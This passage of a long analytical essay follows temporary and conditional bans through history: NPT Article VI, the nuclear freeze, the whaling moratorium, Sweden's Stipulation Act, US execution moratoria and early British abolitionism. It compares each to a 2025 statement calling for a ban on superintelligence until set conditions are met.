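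Castañeda's draft called for negotiations "with all speed and perseverance". Burr's documents show that the American delegation disliked the phrase because critics at later conferences could use it to accuse the nuclear powers of breaking their obligations. The State Department left the phrase out of the substitute text it sent to US Mission Geneva on 5 October. The department also numbered the parts of the sentence so that nobody would misread it as a promise to reach agreement on general and complete disarmament.

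The Americans wanted the agreements to be "verifiable", but the Soviet delegation refused, so the two sides settled on the vaguer "effective measures". The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, saw little harm in a disarmament article. "We will be negotiating here for many years," he told his American counterpart.

In February 1968, Sweden's Alva Myrdal objected that the nuclear powers' obligations had become considerably weaker. She got the word "nuclear" added before "disarmament", along with the phrase "at an early date". The State Department accepted both changes mainly to win the support of non-aligned countries. In the final text, however, "at an early date" applies to ending the arms race, not to disarmament. When the United Nations General Assembly commended the treaty that year, it asked the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate "urgently", but its resolution could not add a deadline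 to the treaty.

The open wording was therefore deliberate. A deadline would have kept the nuclear powers out, and a treaty without a disarmament article might have lost many of the other countries. But India and Brazil had told the other non-aligned delegations that even Mexico's stronger draft did not go far enough. India never joined the treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

### What Article VI requires

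Lawyers still disagree about what the nuclear-weapon states promised in Article VI. Roscini (2015), in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI*, argues that members must negotiate seriously but need not succeed. Courts and arbitrators have held that a country can break a promise to negotiate by delaying abnormally, breaking off talks without justification, or refusing to consider any change to its position.

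In 1996, the International Court of Justice went further, saying in an advisory opinion that Article VI contains an obligation "to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament "in all its aspects". Roscini finds this hard to reconcile with the text, because no country can conclude a disarmament treaty by itself. Article III, by contrast, requires countries without nuclear weapons both to negotiate and to conclude inspection agreements, which suggests that the drafters would have written a similar requirement into Article VI if they had wanted one.

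Castañeda's speech also supports Roscini's reading, since he proposed the article on the understanding that nobody could promise an agreement. But the two readings differ less over time, because a government that negotiated for decades with no intention of disarming would also fail the good-faith test.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons, sued the nuclear-armed states in 2014, accusing them of breaking their obligation to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead. In 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them, so it never decided whether any state had broken that obligation.

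On a third reading, nuclear disarmament has to wait for general disarmament. The preamble, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), mentions eliminating nuclear weapons "pursuant to a Treaty on general and complete disarmament". Castañeda had warned that this phrase would make each nuclear measure "entirely conditional" on such a treaty. The American negotiator Adrian Fisher told allies that the United States would have "major difficulty" supporting abolition before then. Burr takes this to mean that the West needed nuclear weapons as long as Soviet conventional forces were stronger than NATO's.

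On this reading, the nuclear powers have a condition of their own. If *E* stands for "countries eliminate nuclear weapons" and *G* for "the world has agreed on general and complete disarmament", the claim is

*E* → *G*.

This reading has the same form as the superintelligence statement's claim that the ban ends only if its conditions are met, but here the condition protects those who have the technology. Because hardly anyone expects general disarmament, a government could claim to support abolition and keep its weapons indefinitely. Roscini rejects the reading because Article VI lists its three subjects without ranking them or requiring one to come before another. The article's wording supports him, but the preamble does not.

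Each camp can find support for its methods in the text of Article VI. Roscini thinks arms-control agreements comply with the article if they are first steps towards disarmament, but not if governments use them to postpone it indefinitely. The two kinds of agreement can look identical for many years. *The Meaning of Article VI*, a legal analysis, interprets the article as requiring negotiations aimed at eliminating nuclear weapons, but still describes its exact scope as uncertain.

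### How the two camps moved apart

The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995, its members had to choose between extending it indefinitely and renewing it for one or more fixed periods. Fixed periods would have given countries without nuclear weapons a recurring chance to ask for disarmament in return for renewal. The members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, in exchange for a stronger review process and political commitments, including a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals.

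Arms controllers saw this as a clear success because the treaty's limits on the spread of nuclear weapons no longer had an end date. Abolitionists had given up a source of leverage in return for promises. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never come into force. According to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, nine more countries must ratify it first, including the United States, Russia and China. In the mid-1990s Britain described nuclear disarmament as its "ultimate goal", according to the Acronym Institute. Both camps could welcome that phrase because it had no date attached.

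Abolitionists won a stronger promise at the 2000 review conference. The nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, as one of 13 practical steps to carry out Article VI. Politically, this went beyond a duty to negotiate, but it set no deadline. Some lawyers argue that a review conference document like this one can guide the interpretation of the treaty. By 2003, however, the United States had withdrawn its support for the 13 steps.

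The 2005 conference failed to agree on a substantive document, and the 2010 conference was the last to agree on one. Meanwhile, many governments and campaigners had lost patience with a process in which the nuclear powers could veto any text. They organised conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment, and then negotiated a treaty without the nuclear powers.

In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans its members from developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined. A nuclear-armed country can destroy its weapons before joining, or join first and then destroy them under a binding plan with deadlines. The treaty sets no end date and no condition for lifting the ban, though a member may withdraw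 after giving 12 months' notice.

In 2017, 49 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, abolitionists wrote a stricter treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Almost all the countries that joined it are still members of the 1968 treaty, and they present the ban as a way of carrying out Article VI. This split was milder than a coalition breaking up, because the abolitionists continued to support the shared treaty.

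### The arguments over the 2017 treaty

Supporters of the 2017 treaty argue from the effects of nuclear weapons. IPPNW (2026), an international federation of doctors, has argued since the 1980s that medicine has no adequate response to nuclear war, so prevention is the only remedy. Its co-president, Kati Juva, spoke at the treaty's first review conference. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the same conference that "total elimination" was the only guarantee against another use of the weapons, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

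Supporters also point out that treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons, and argue that a ban makes a weapon less respectable even among countries that refuse to join. For example, banks and pension funds may stop investing in the companies that make the weapon, and allied governments may find it harder to host. Above all, a ban lets countries act without permission from the governments that have the weapons.

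Even a convinced abolitionist can have doubts about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No nuclear-armed country has joined, so no warheads have been dismantled under it. It also leaves many details of how to verify disarmament to be settled later. Governments that never had nuclear weapons could join while giving up little and feel that they had done their part.

Arms controllers who oppose the treaty say it ignores why countries want nuclear weapons. A Polish or South Korean government that relies on American protection will not give up that protection just because other countries have declared the weapons illegal. Campaigners can also put more pressure on democracies than on Russia, China or North Korea, so a successful campaign might disarm the democracies first. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join.

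But an arms controller can also support the ban. Public pressure for abolition may make governments more willing to accept smaller steps, and the ban reinforces the promise by countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Burr thinks that disappointment with the nuclear powers' lack of progress on Article VI helped build support for the ban.

The historical record supports the arms controllers' view of how warheads are eliminated. Burr puts the American and Russian arsenals at 85% below their Cold War levels, and the two governments made those cuts through their own decisions and agreements before the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons existed. Abolitionists can reply that the cuts stopped well short of zero and that the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in 2026.

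The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026. According to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), the treaty's members condemned the "fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every other country to join. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating an international trust fund. Arms controllers who think deterrence is necessary for now would find the declaration hard to endorse.

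### The 2026 Review Conference

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document. It was the first time three review conferences in a row had failed (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*).

A dispute over Iran was the immediate reason the 2026 NPT Review Conference did not adopt its draft document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward.

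Earlier review conferences failed for similar reasons. In 2015, the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time. Jiji Press instead blames differences over nuclear disarmament in *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

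Goodman is more convincing about what stopped the final document, but the disagreement over disarmament had already changed its contents. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear-weapon states working together, despite their rivalries, to remove specific commitments. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions, which included references to the urgency of disarmament, criticism of countries that were modernising or expanding their arsenals, and references to a successor to the last American-Russian nuclear arms treaty.

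Later drafts also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply possessing nuclear weapons indefinitely, which answers abolitionists' main worry about the 1995 decision. The last draft still mentioned Article VI and the 2017 treaty, but it asked the nuclear-weapon states only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms-control discussions. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* notes that Article VI already requires these states to negotiate. The delegates might have adopted a document that asked for less than the treaty does if they had settled their dispute over Iran.

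The failure left Article VI unchanged. Changing the treaty requires a formal amendment, whereas the science academies could drop societal consensus from their conditions for genome editing by publishing a new report. However weak the latest draft is, abolitionists can therefore still quote the 1968 text, but its permanence did not make the nuclear powers act on it.

Viet told the delegates that they shared the goal of a world without nuclear weapons but disagreed on how to achieve it. He warned that they would never achieve it unless they agreed on how. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found that the members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The next review conference is due in 2031.

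### The nuclear freeze campaign

In the early 1980s, American campaigners built a much broader coalition around the word "freeze". Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them.

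Abolitionists could support a freeze as the first step towards disarmament. Arms controllers could support it because both superpowers would keep their existing arsenals, so deterrence would continue. Voters who disliked the arms race could support it without taking a view on disarmament or deterrence. The proposal also applied equally to both superpowers, which made it harder for opponents to call it surrender.

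The proposed nuclear freeze was popular. In 1982, about a million people demonstrated in New York against the arms race, and voters approved a freeze in every state that held a referendum on it except Arizona, nine out of ten. Polls found that around seven in ten Americans were in favour, but support dropped sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat or gain an advantage.

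Supporters in Congress had to turn the word "freeze" into a resolution. The version by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield asked the American and Soviet governments to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze. Activists who expected an immediate halt could accept this, and so could legislators who wanted a goal for future talks. The word had become so popular that opponents of the freeze used it too. President Reagan supported a rival resolution that called for a freeze at equal and much lower levels, which in practice allowed the United States to continue its build-up until the Soviet Union agreed to reductions.

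In August 1982, the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 for an alternative closer to Reagan's position. The following spring it debated the freeze for weeks. Opponents asked which weapons the freeze would stop and whether the United States could replace ageing submarines and bombers, and the sponsors struggled to give consistent answers. On 4 May 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution 278 to 149, after adding a clause that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a reasonable period. The campaign's simple slogan did not cover how the freeze would end, but the question came up as soon as legislators began to draft.

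Later that month, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile carrying ten warheads. Some members voted for both the freeze and the missile. They could defend this by treating the freeze as a negotiating goal and the missile as a way to pressure the Soviet Union, but many activists thought a freeze that allowed a new missile was meaningless. The Senate rejected the freeze in October by 58 votes to 40. Campaigners then sought a binding law cutting off funds for testing and deployment as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint, but Congress did not pass it.

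The campaign still made arms control a leading political issue, and Reagan later signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much of that change came from the movement and how much from Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. The campaign's open wording worked much better for winning referendums than for writing legislation.

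### A promised goal and a barrier

Article VI sets disarmament as the goal without specifying how to reach it, whereas the superintelligence statement calls for a ban and leaves open whether the ban should ever end. The proposed nuclear freeze is closer to the statement, since it would have stopped new weapons without settling whether existing ones should ever be eliminated.

The difference affects who benefits when nothing further happens.

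| Text | What it settles | What it leaves open | Who benefits if nothing more happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article VI | Disarmament is the goal | The date and the steps | Countries that have nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear freeze, if both governments had adopted it | No new weapons | Whether the existing ones go | Countries content with their present arsenals |
| 2017 treaty | No nuclear weapons for its members | How to persuade the countries outside | Nuclear-armed countries that stay outside |
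| 2025 statement, if enacted | No superintelligence until both conditions hold | Whether the ban ever ends | People who never want superintelligence |

Delay frustrated the abolitionists under Article VI because the nuclear powers kept their weapons while the talks went on. Under an enacted ban on superintelligence, delay would frustrate the "not yet" camp. Yoshua Bengio or Daniel Kokotajlo might then be waiting for others to act, as Mexico was, but with a weaker text to cite, because the statement does not promise to lift the ban. Until a legislature enacts the ban, delay hurts both camps and benefits the companies trying to build superintelligence.

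Beatrice Fihn has supported both a ban on nuclear weapons and the 2025 statement. She led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the prohibition treaty. Hardin lists her as a Nobel laureate, although the prize went to the campaign. The press release doesn't quote her comparing the two causes. They differ in that opponents of nuclear weapons have to persuade nine governments to give up something they already have, while no government or company has a superintelligence yet.

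## Three temporary bans whose conditions came up for judgement

Somebody had to decide whether a temporary ban's conditions had been met in the cases of commercial whaling, new nuclear reactors in Sweden and executions in several American states. In each case, people who never wanted the activity to go ahead had backed the same text as people who expected that it would. Heritable genome editing and Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not led to such a decision, because scientists still agree that the editing is not ready and Article VI sets no test that anyone could pass. This section covers only bans whose conditions somebody had to judge, which leaves out every coalition whose conditions nobody tested, so the three cases cannot show how often coalitions split.

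### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission regulates whaling among the countries that have joined a 1946 treaty. In July 1982 its members voted to set catch limits for all commercial whaling at zero from the 1985/86 season. The rule, paragraph 10(e) in the Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, also committed them to review the zero limits based on "the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess the effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

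Many of the ban's supporters described it as temporary. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) quotes a British delegate who told the 1981 meeting, "what we had in mind is a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Sweden had said in 1979 that it was prepared to discuss reopening whaling on the basis of scientific results. Morishita, a Japanese fisheries scientist who later chaired the commission, concludes that the rule required members to set new limits once the science was ready, but members had promised only to "consider" setting them.

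The voting rules mattered more than the delegates' assurances. A change to catch limits needs three quarters of the votes cast. According to *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (1995), the moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. That was 78% of the votes cast, and the moratorium would have failed if two supporters had voted against it. Setting limits above zero takes the same majority, so slightly more than a quarter of the voters can keep the ban in force indefinitely. If the members had made the ban expire in 1990 unless they renewed it, a minority of that size could have ended it by blocking renewal.

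The commission's scientists spent about eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches from surveys and records of past hunting. It estimates *D*, the size of a stock as a share of its size before whaling began. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* reported that the method would allow no hunting below 54% of the original number and would let stocks recover to more than 70%. Above the 54% threshold, the basic formula for the annual limit is

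3 × *μ* × (*D* − 0.54) × *P*,

where *P* is the present number of whales and *μ* measures how productive the stock is. For example, a stock of 10,000 whales at 80% of its original size, with *μ* at 1%, would have a limit of 78 whales a year. Because nobody knows these quantities exactly, the program calculates a range of possible limits and chooses one from the cautious half. The fisheries scientist Doug Butterworth thought that almost every fishery in the world would have to close under such a strict rule, but some stocks of minke whales were large enough to pass.

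In 1993 the scientists unanimously recommended the finished method, but the commission declined to adopt it. Philip Hammond, the British chairman of the scientific committee, resigned. In a letter that Morishita reprints, he wrote that the commission's reasons "were nothing to do with science" and asked what the point of such a committee was. He told The Independent that adopting the method would not have committed anyone to ending the moratorium, since governments still had to settle how to inspect whaling fleets and whether whales could be killed humanely.

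The International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure a year later, in May 1994, but its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) put off using it until members had also written rules for inspection and observation. They had good reason to want inspectors, because they had just learned that the Soviet Union had concealed large catches, including blue and right whales. At the same meeting, members voted 23 to 1 to create a sanctuary in the Southern Ocean, according to the commission's *Final Press Release* (1994). The sanctuary bans commercial whaling "irrespective of the conservation status" of the stocks. Opponents of whaling had thus added an unconditional ban in one region, while the conditional ban remained in force everywhere.

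Governments negotiated over inspection for another 12 years. In 2004, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, the chairman proposed a package that would have ended the zero limits on a fixed date and confined whaling to national waters for an initial period, perhaps five years. Some governments objected to any link between agreeing on inspection and lifting the ban. Japan put its own version to a vote in 2005 and lost 29 to 23, and by 2006 the talks had reached an impasse. Morishita complains that whenever the whaling side accepted one condition, its opponents proposed another. The opponents blamed the whaling countries for resisting international observers and refusing to pay for enforcement.

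### How the reasons for the whaling ban changed

The case against whaling was partly ethical from the beginning. In 1979, Britain wanted both better killing methods and evidence that stocks had recovered, although paragraph 10(e) mentions only the stocks. As minke whales turned out to be plentiful, the ethical argument became more important. D'Amato and Chopra (1991), in *Whales*, argued that international law was moving from conserving whales towards granting them an entitlement to life. *Calling off the Hunt*, a law note in favour of the ban, claims that the United States, Britain and Australia came to support it because they believed whales had a right to life.

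That overstates the British government's position in 1993. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1993), the Labour MP Glenda Jackson called for "a permanent and total ban on all whaling". John Gummer, the Conservative minister responsible, replied that the commission existed "to manage whaling, not to abolish it". He told her that she was harming her own cause, because Britain could hardly hold Norway and Japan to the treaty while rejecting its purpose. Gummer had three conditions for even discussing a return to whaling, including a more humane way to kill whales. Formally, he supported a temporary ban, and he was asking Jackson, who wanted a permanent one, to argue in the same terms.

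Many campaigners did so for tactical reasons. Animal People's *NGOs ask IWC to boost whale-watching, not whaling* (1995) describes a draft statement for a wide range of campaign groups, which urged governments to keep discussing humane killing and to teach the public the ethical arguments against commercial whaling. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, has since asked governments to reaffirm the moratorium because it is time for commercial whaling "to end for good". These campaigners could defend a temporary measure for decades without giving up their aim, because under the voting rules they could win by blocking a decision.

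Some supporters of the moratorium kept to its original terms. Sweden had voted for it, but when Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, the Swedish foreign minister, Margaretha af Ugglas, said her country could accept limited whaling that did not wipe out the whales being hunted. Sweden's support did not change the result, because the whaling countries were still far short of a three-quarters majority.

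### How Iceland and Japan left

Norway had formally objected to the 1982 decision and so was not legally bound by it. Iceland had not objected, and it left the International Whaling Commission in 1992. It returned in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, after members voted 19 to 18 to recognise its membership. The commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002) reproduces the reservation, which was a conditional ban of Iceland's own. Iceland promised not to authorise commercial whaling before 2006, or after that "while progress is being made" in the talks on inspection. It resumed whaling in 2006, the year the talks failed.

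Japan stayed much longer. It had withdrawn its objection to the moratorium and hunted under an exemption for scientific research, though critics regarded its hunt as commercial whaling. In 2010 the commission's leaders proposed a ten-year truce that would have kept the moratorium in the rules but allowed some whaling, with smaller catches. Morishita says the proposal failed because campaign groups and the press presented it as the end of the ban. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018), Japan had agreed to cut its Antarctic quota from 935 whales to 200 by 2020, but would not accept a date for ending its hunt there.

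In September 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese plan to allow whaling from healthy stocks. By 40 votes to 27, members adopted the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2018-5* (2018), which reaffirmed the moratorium and set the goal of restoring whales to their "pre-industrial levels". The scientists' formula would have allowed hunting once a stock passed 54% of its original size, so the new goal was far more demanding. The resolution was not binding, but it left Japan little hope of a different judgement.

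Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) announced on 26 December that Japan would leave the commission, complaining that members had never properly considered changing the moratorium, though they were obliged to do so "by 1990 at the latest". Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, while ending its Antarctic hunt. It said it would calculate catch limits by the commission's method, which scientists had designed for lifting the ban.

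The moratorium is still in force. Opponents of whaling kept their majority and the moratorium's wording, but lost the cooperation of Japan, which had waited three decades for the review. The effect on whales is less clear. Japan's departure weakened international supervision, but it also stopped Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, which years of negotiation had not done.

### The Swedish Stipulation Act

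In Sweden, the two camps governed together after three non-socialist parties won the 1976 election and Thorbjörn Fälldin became prime minister. His Centre Party opposed nuclear power, while its Liberal and Conservative partners supported it. According to Folkkampanjen, the Swedish anti-nuclear campaign, the partners would not govern with the Centre Party unless it allowed the completed Barsebäck 2 reactor to start. Fälldin gave way. Two years later, *Nuclear power divides Swedish coalition*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, reported that members of his own party had called him a traitor.

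The government agreed on a condition for the next reactors. Under the Stipulation Act of April 1977, an owner needed special permission to load a new reactor with fuel. An owner who planned to have the spent fuel reprocessed had to show "how and where an absolutely safe final storage" of the remaining high-level waste was possible, in the translation by SKB, the Swedish nuclear waste company. An owner who did not plan to reprocess had to show the same for the spent fuel itself.

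Both sides could vote for the law because they disagreed about whether its condition could be met. Folkkampanjen describes the Act as the Centre Party's attempt to stop the expansion of nuclear power, and anyone who doubted that radioactive waste could ever be absolutely safe could read it as a permanent ban. The pro-nuclear parties could read it as a task for engineers, as industry did. *Model or Muddle?*, a study of Swedish waste policy, describes how the Act pushed the companies to start a rapid research project. Within about a year they had a plan to seal the waste in glass and bury it some 500 metres down in granite.

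The State Power Board then applied to fuel its Ringhals 3 reactor. The energy minister, Olof Johansson of the Centre Party, ordered a separate review, *Radioactive waste from nuclear power* (1978), which used different assumptions from the industry's to calculate the radiation doses from leaking waste. The cabinet had to choose between expert assessments, and the word "absolutely" set no numerical limit to judge them against.

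The parties compromised on the words "how and where". They agreed that the industry had shown how to store the waste but needed to drill further to show where. The agreement soon collapsed. Fälldin's party also wanted to stop funding another reactor, Forsmark 3, which its partners wanted to finish. Fälldin resigned on 5 October 1978, two years after taking office. Petersson (1979), in *The Government Crisis in Sweden*, attributes the government's fall to nuclear power alone. The parties first argued about whether the industry had met the condition, but by the end they were arguing about whether Sweden should have more reactors at all.

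A Liberal minority government took over, and the industry drilled at a new site. In March 1979 the nuclear inspectorate accepted the results, although most of the geologists advising it did not think the rock met the requirement. That same week, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power, agreed to a referendum, and parliament stopped new reactors from loading fuel until voters had decided.

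All three options in the referendum on 23 March 1980 involved giving up nuclear power eventually. Lines 1 and 2 would first complete and use 12 reactors. Line 2 differed from Line 1 mainly in calling for more public ownership and energy saving. Line 3 would stop the expansion and close the six operating reactors within ten years. Line 1 won 18.9% of the vote, Line 2 won 39.1% and Line 3 won 38.7%. The remaining votes were blank.

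Folkkampanjen, which had campaigned for Line 3, says the government had decided beforehand that a combined majority for Lines 1 and 2 would mean the industry's storage method satisfied the Stipulation Act. If so, voters settled a geological question that was not on the ballot. Fälldin had by then returned as prime minister, leading the same three parties, and his government let the new reactors load fuel. The coalition had broken up in a dispute over the condition, and its parties could govern together again once they had left the larger decision to the voters.

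Parliament replaced the Act in 1984 with a law that required an acceptable method of disposal instead of an absolutely safe one. Parliament also set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, but in 2010 it voted to allow new reactors to replace old ones. Construction of the permanent store for spent fuel began only in January 2025, nearly 48 years after the Stipulation Act.

### Executions in the United States

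On 3 February 1997, the American Bar Association, the largest organisation of American lawyers, called on every state with the death penalty to stop executions until it met certain standards. The Philadelphia Bar Association's *Resolution Calling for a Moratorium on Capital Punishment* (1997) quotes the standards' two aims, to ensure fair and impartial procedures and to "minimize the risk that innocent persons may be executed".

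The American Bar Association (1997) passed the resolution by 280 votes to 119. The association already opposed executing people with intellectual disabilities and people who were under 18 at the time of the crime, but otherwise it took "no position on the death penalty". A lawyer who supported capital punishment could therefore vote to suspend it. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers restated its "vigorous opposition" to all executions in *Commending the ABA for its Call for an Immediate Moratorium*. As Tsvi did in a comment on the superintelligence statement, the defence lawyers recorded their own view separately and left the shared text unchanged.

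Not everyone accepted that the resolution was neutral. The Associated Press reported that the association's own president and the Clinton administration had opposed it. According to Prison Legal News' *ABA Calls for Halt to Executions*, Senator Orrin Hatch cited the resolution as proof that the association had become too political and liberal. The critics had some reason for suspicion, because the word "minimize" sets no level of risk at which executions may resume, so an opponent of the death penalty can always propose another safeguard. But a supporter of the death penalty also had good grounds for wanting a halt, because courts had sentenced innocent people to death.

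The association could not stop executions, and it left each state to judge its own procedures. The best-known test came in Illinois, where Governor George Ryan, a Republican who supported capital punishment, suspended executions in January 2000. Since 1977 the state had executed 12 people and exonerated 13 who had been on death row. Ryan wanted to be certain that everyone facing execution was guilty, a stricter condition than minimising the risk of executing an innocent person.

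In April 2002 a commission that Ryan had appointed made 85 recommendations, including recording police interrogations in murder cases. Its members all agreed that no system could guarantee that an innocent person would never again be sentenced to death. Taken literally, Ryan's condition was therefore impossible to meet. A narrow majority of the commission favoured abolition. Ryan cleared death row before leaving office in January 2003, pardoning four prisoners and reducing the sentences of more than 160 others.

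Legislators adopted some of the reforms, and the next two governors kept the moratorium. Prosecutors continued to seek death sentences, so the state paid for capital trials but carried out no executions. In January 2011 both houses voted for abolition, by 60 to 54 and 32 to 25. Governor Pat Quinn, a Democrat who had supported the death penalty, signed the bill on 9 March. He had concluded that Illinois could not build a system free of mistakes and discrimination. Some people who had wanted only a temporary halt came to support a permanent one because they had tried to meet the condition for ending it and decided that it was impossible to meet.

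Maryland's governor, Parris Glendening, suspended executions in May 2002 while researchers at the University of Maryland finished a study of racial bias. They reported in January 2003 that prosecutors were more likely to seek the death penalty when the victim was white, and that their decision also depended heavily on the county. Glendening's successor, Robert Ehrlich, took office the same month and ended the moratorium anyway. He had campaigned against it and preferred to review each case himself. Maryland executed one man in 2004 and another in 2005.

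The evidence in Maryland pointed towards continuing the halt, but voters had elected a new governor, and executions resumed. Two people were executed before the state's highest court stopped executions in December 2006, because officials had not followed the proper procedure for adopting rules on lethal injection. Abolitionists kept campaigning, and the legislature abolished the death penalty in 2013, as Illinois had done.

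A suspension can help abolitionists even if it was not designed to. In 1965 Britain suspended the death penalty for murder for five years, and in 1969 Parliament made the change permanent. During a suspension, people can see how the courts and prisons manage without executions. A ban on superintelligence might similarly let people see how well they manage with narrower tools.

### Who judged the conditions

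| | Whaling | Swedish reactors | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A scientific review of stocks, and later an inspection scheme | "Absolutely safe" final storage of waste | Fair procedures and little risk of executing the innocent |
| Who judged | Member governments, needing a three-quarters majority | The cabinet, then the inspectorate, a new government and, indirectly, voters | Governors and state legislatures |
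| Was it met? | Scientists finished the method; governments never agreed on inspection | The cabinet said not yet in 1978; later authorities said yes | Illinois concluded that it could not be; Maryland resumed without meeting it |
| What "never" advocates did | Defended the moratorium and added a sanctuary | Disputed the industry's evidence and campaigned for Line 3 | Supported the halts while campaigning for abolition |
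| Result for the coalition | The ban survived; Iceland left and later returned, and Japan left | The government fell, then the same parties reunited | Some supporters of a temporary halt accepted abolition |

In all three cases, the people deciding whether the original condition had been met changed it. Whaling governments added requirements, the Swedish cabinet divided one requirement in two, and Ehrlich replaced a general test with his own review of each case. Precise science did not prevent this. The whaling ban stayed in place even though the formula gave an exact number for each stock, while Sweden let its reactors go ahead under the standard "absolutely safe", which set no number.

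Who had the power to decide mattered more than how precise the test was. Under the whaling rules, slightly more than a quarter of the voters could block a change, while in Maryland one official could end the halt on his own. The whaling commission's members could keep reviewing their ban without ever lifting it, so in a law based on the superintelligence statement, a review date alone would not protect "not yet" signatories. The law would also need to set a deadline for whoever judges the test to give an answer.

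The money at stake may also have affected the results. Only Sweden's authorities declared the condition met, and the industry there had finished reactors that it could not use. Whaling was a small business by the 1980s, and no comparable industry depended on executions. Companies hoping to build superintelligence would be more like the Swedish reactor owners, with expensive data centres ready to use as soon as somebody ruled that the conditions were met.

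## How abolitionists and reformers split inside single-issue movements

Whaling governments and Swedish ministers split over a written condition. A movement can split without one, into abolitionists, who want a practice to stop completely, and reformers, who want to limit it or make it less harmful. Some reformers would accept an improved version of the practice, while others think small steps are the quickest way to end it.

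Abolitionists resemble people who take the "never" position on superintelligence, but reformers correspond less closely to "not yet". A reformer who would accept humane slaughterhouses is like a signatory who would accept a safe superintelligence. A reformer who wants to close every slaughterhouse gradually shares the abolitionists' goal and disagrees only about how to reach it. Slavery, animal farming and abortion all existed when campaigners took them on, so delay favours those who defend the practice, as it does with nuclear weapons.

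### Gradual and immediate abolition in Britain

Scott Alexander likened the superintelligence statement to early calls to abolish slavery, but Britain's main anti-slavery society of the 1820s did not at first ask for immediate abolition. Parliament had outlawed the slave trade in 1807 but left slavery legal in the colonies. In 1823, William Wilberforce, Thomas Clarkson and others founded the Society for the Mitigation and Gradual Abolition of Slavery Throughout the British Dominions. The name covered both those who mainly wanted kinder treatment of enslaved people and those who wanted slavery to end.

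That May, the House of Commons resolved that enslaved people should be free as soon as this was compatible with their well-being, the safety of the colonies and a fair regard for private property. These were conditions for ending slavery, not for permitting it, so slavery would continue as long as its defenders could argue that one of them had not been met.

A year later, the Quaker campaigner Elizabeth Heyrick, in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*, accused the movement's leaders of falling for a slaveholders' trick. She argued that outrage is strongest when people first learn of a wrong and then fades, so someone who agreed to tolerate slavery for one more month could end up tolerating it indefinitely. The prospect of gradual emancipation, she wrote, "would beget a gradual indifference to emancipation itself".

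Heyrick also attacked the usual reason for waiting, that enslaved people were not ready for freedom. She argued that if slavery had degraded them, they could hardly become ready while it lasted. She compared the policy to keeping a patient in a plague hospital until he was fit to enjoy pure air. Critics of the superintelligence statement similarly complain that the ban could prevent the public buy-in needed to lift it.

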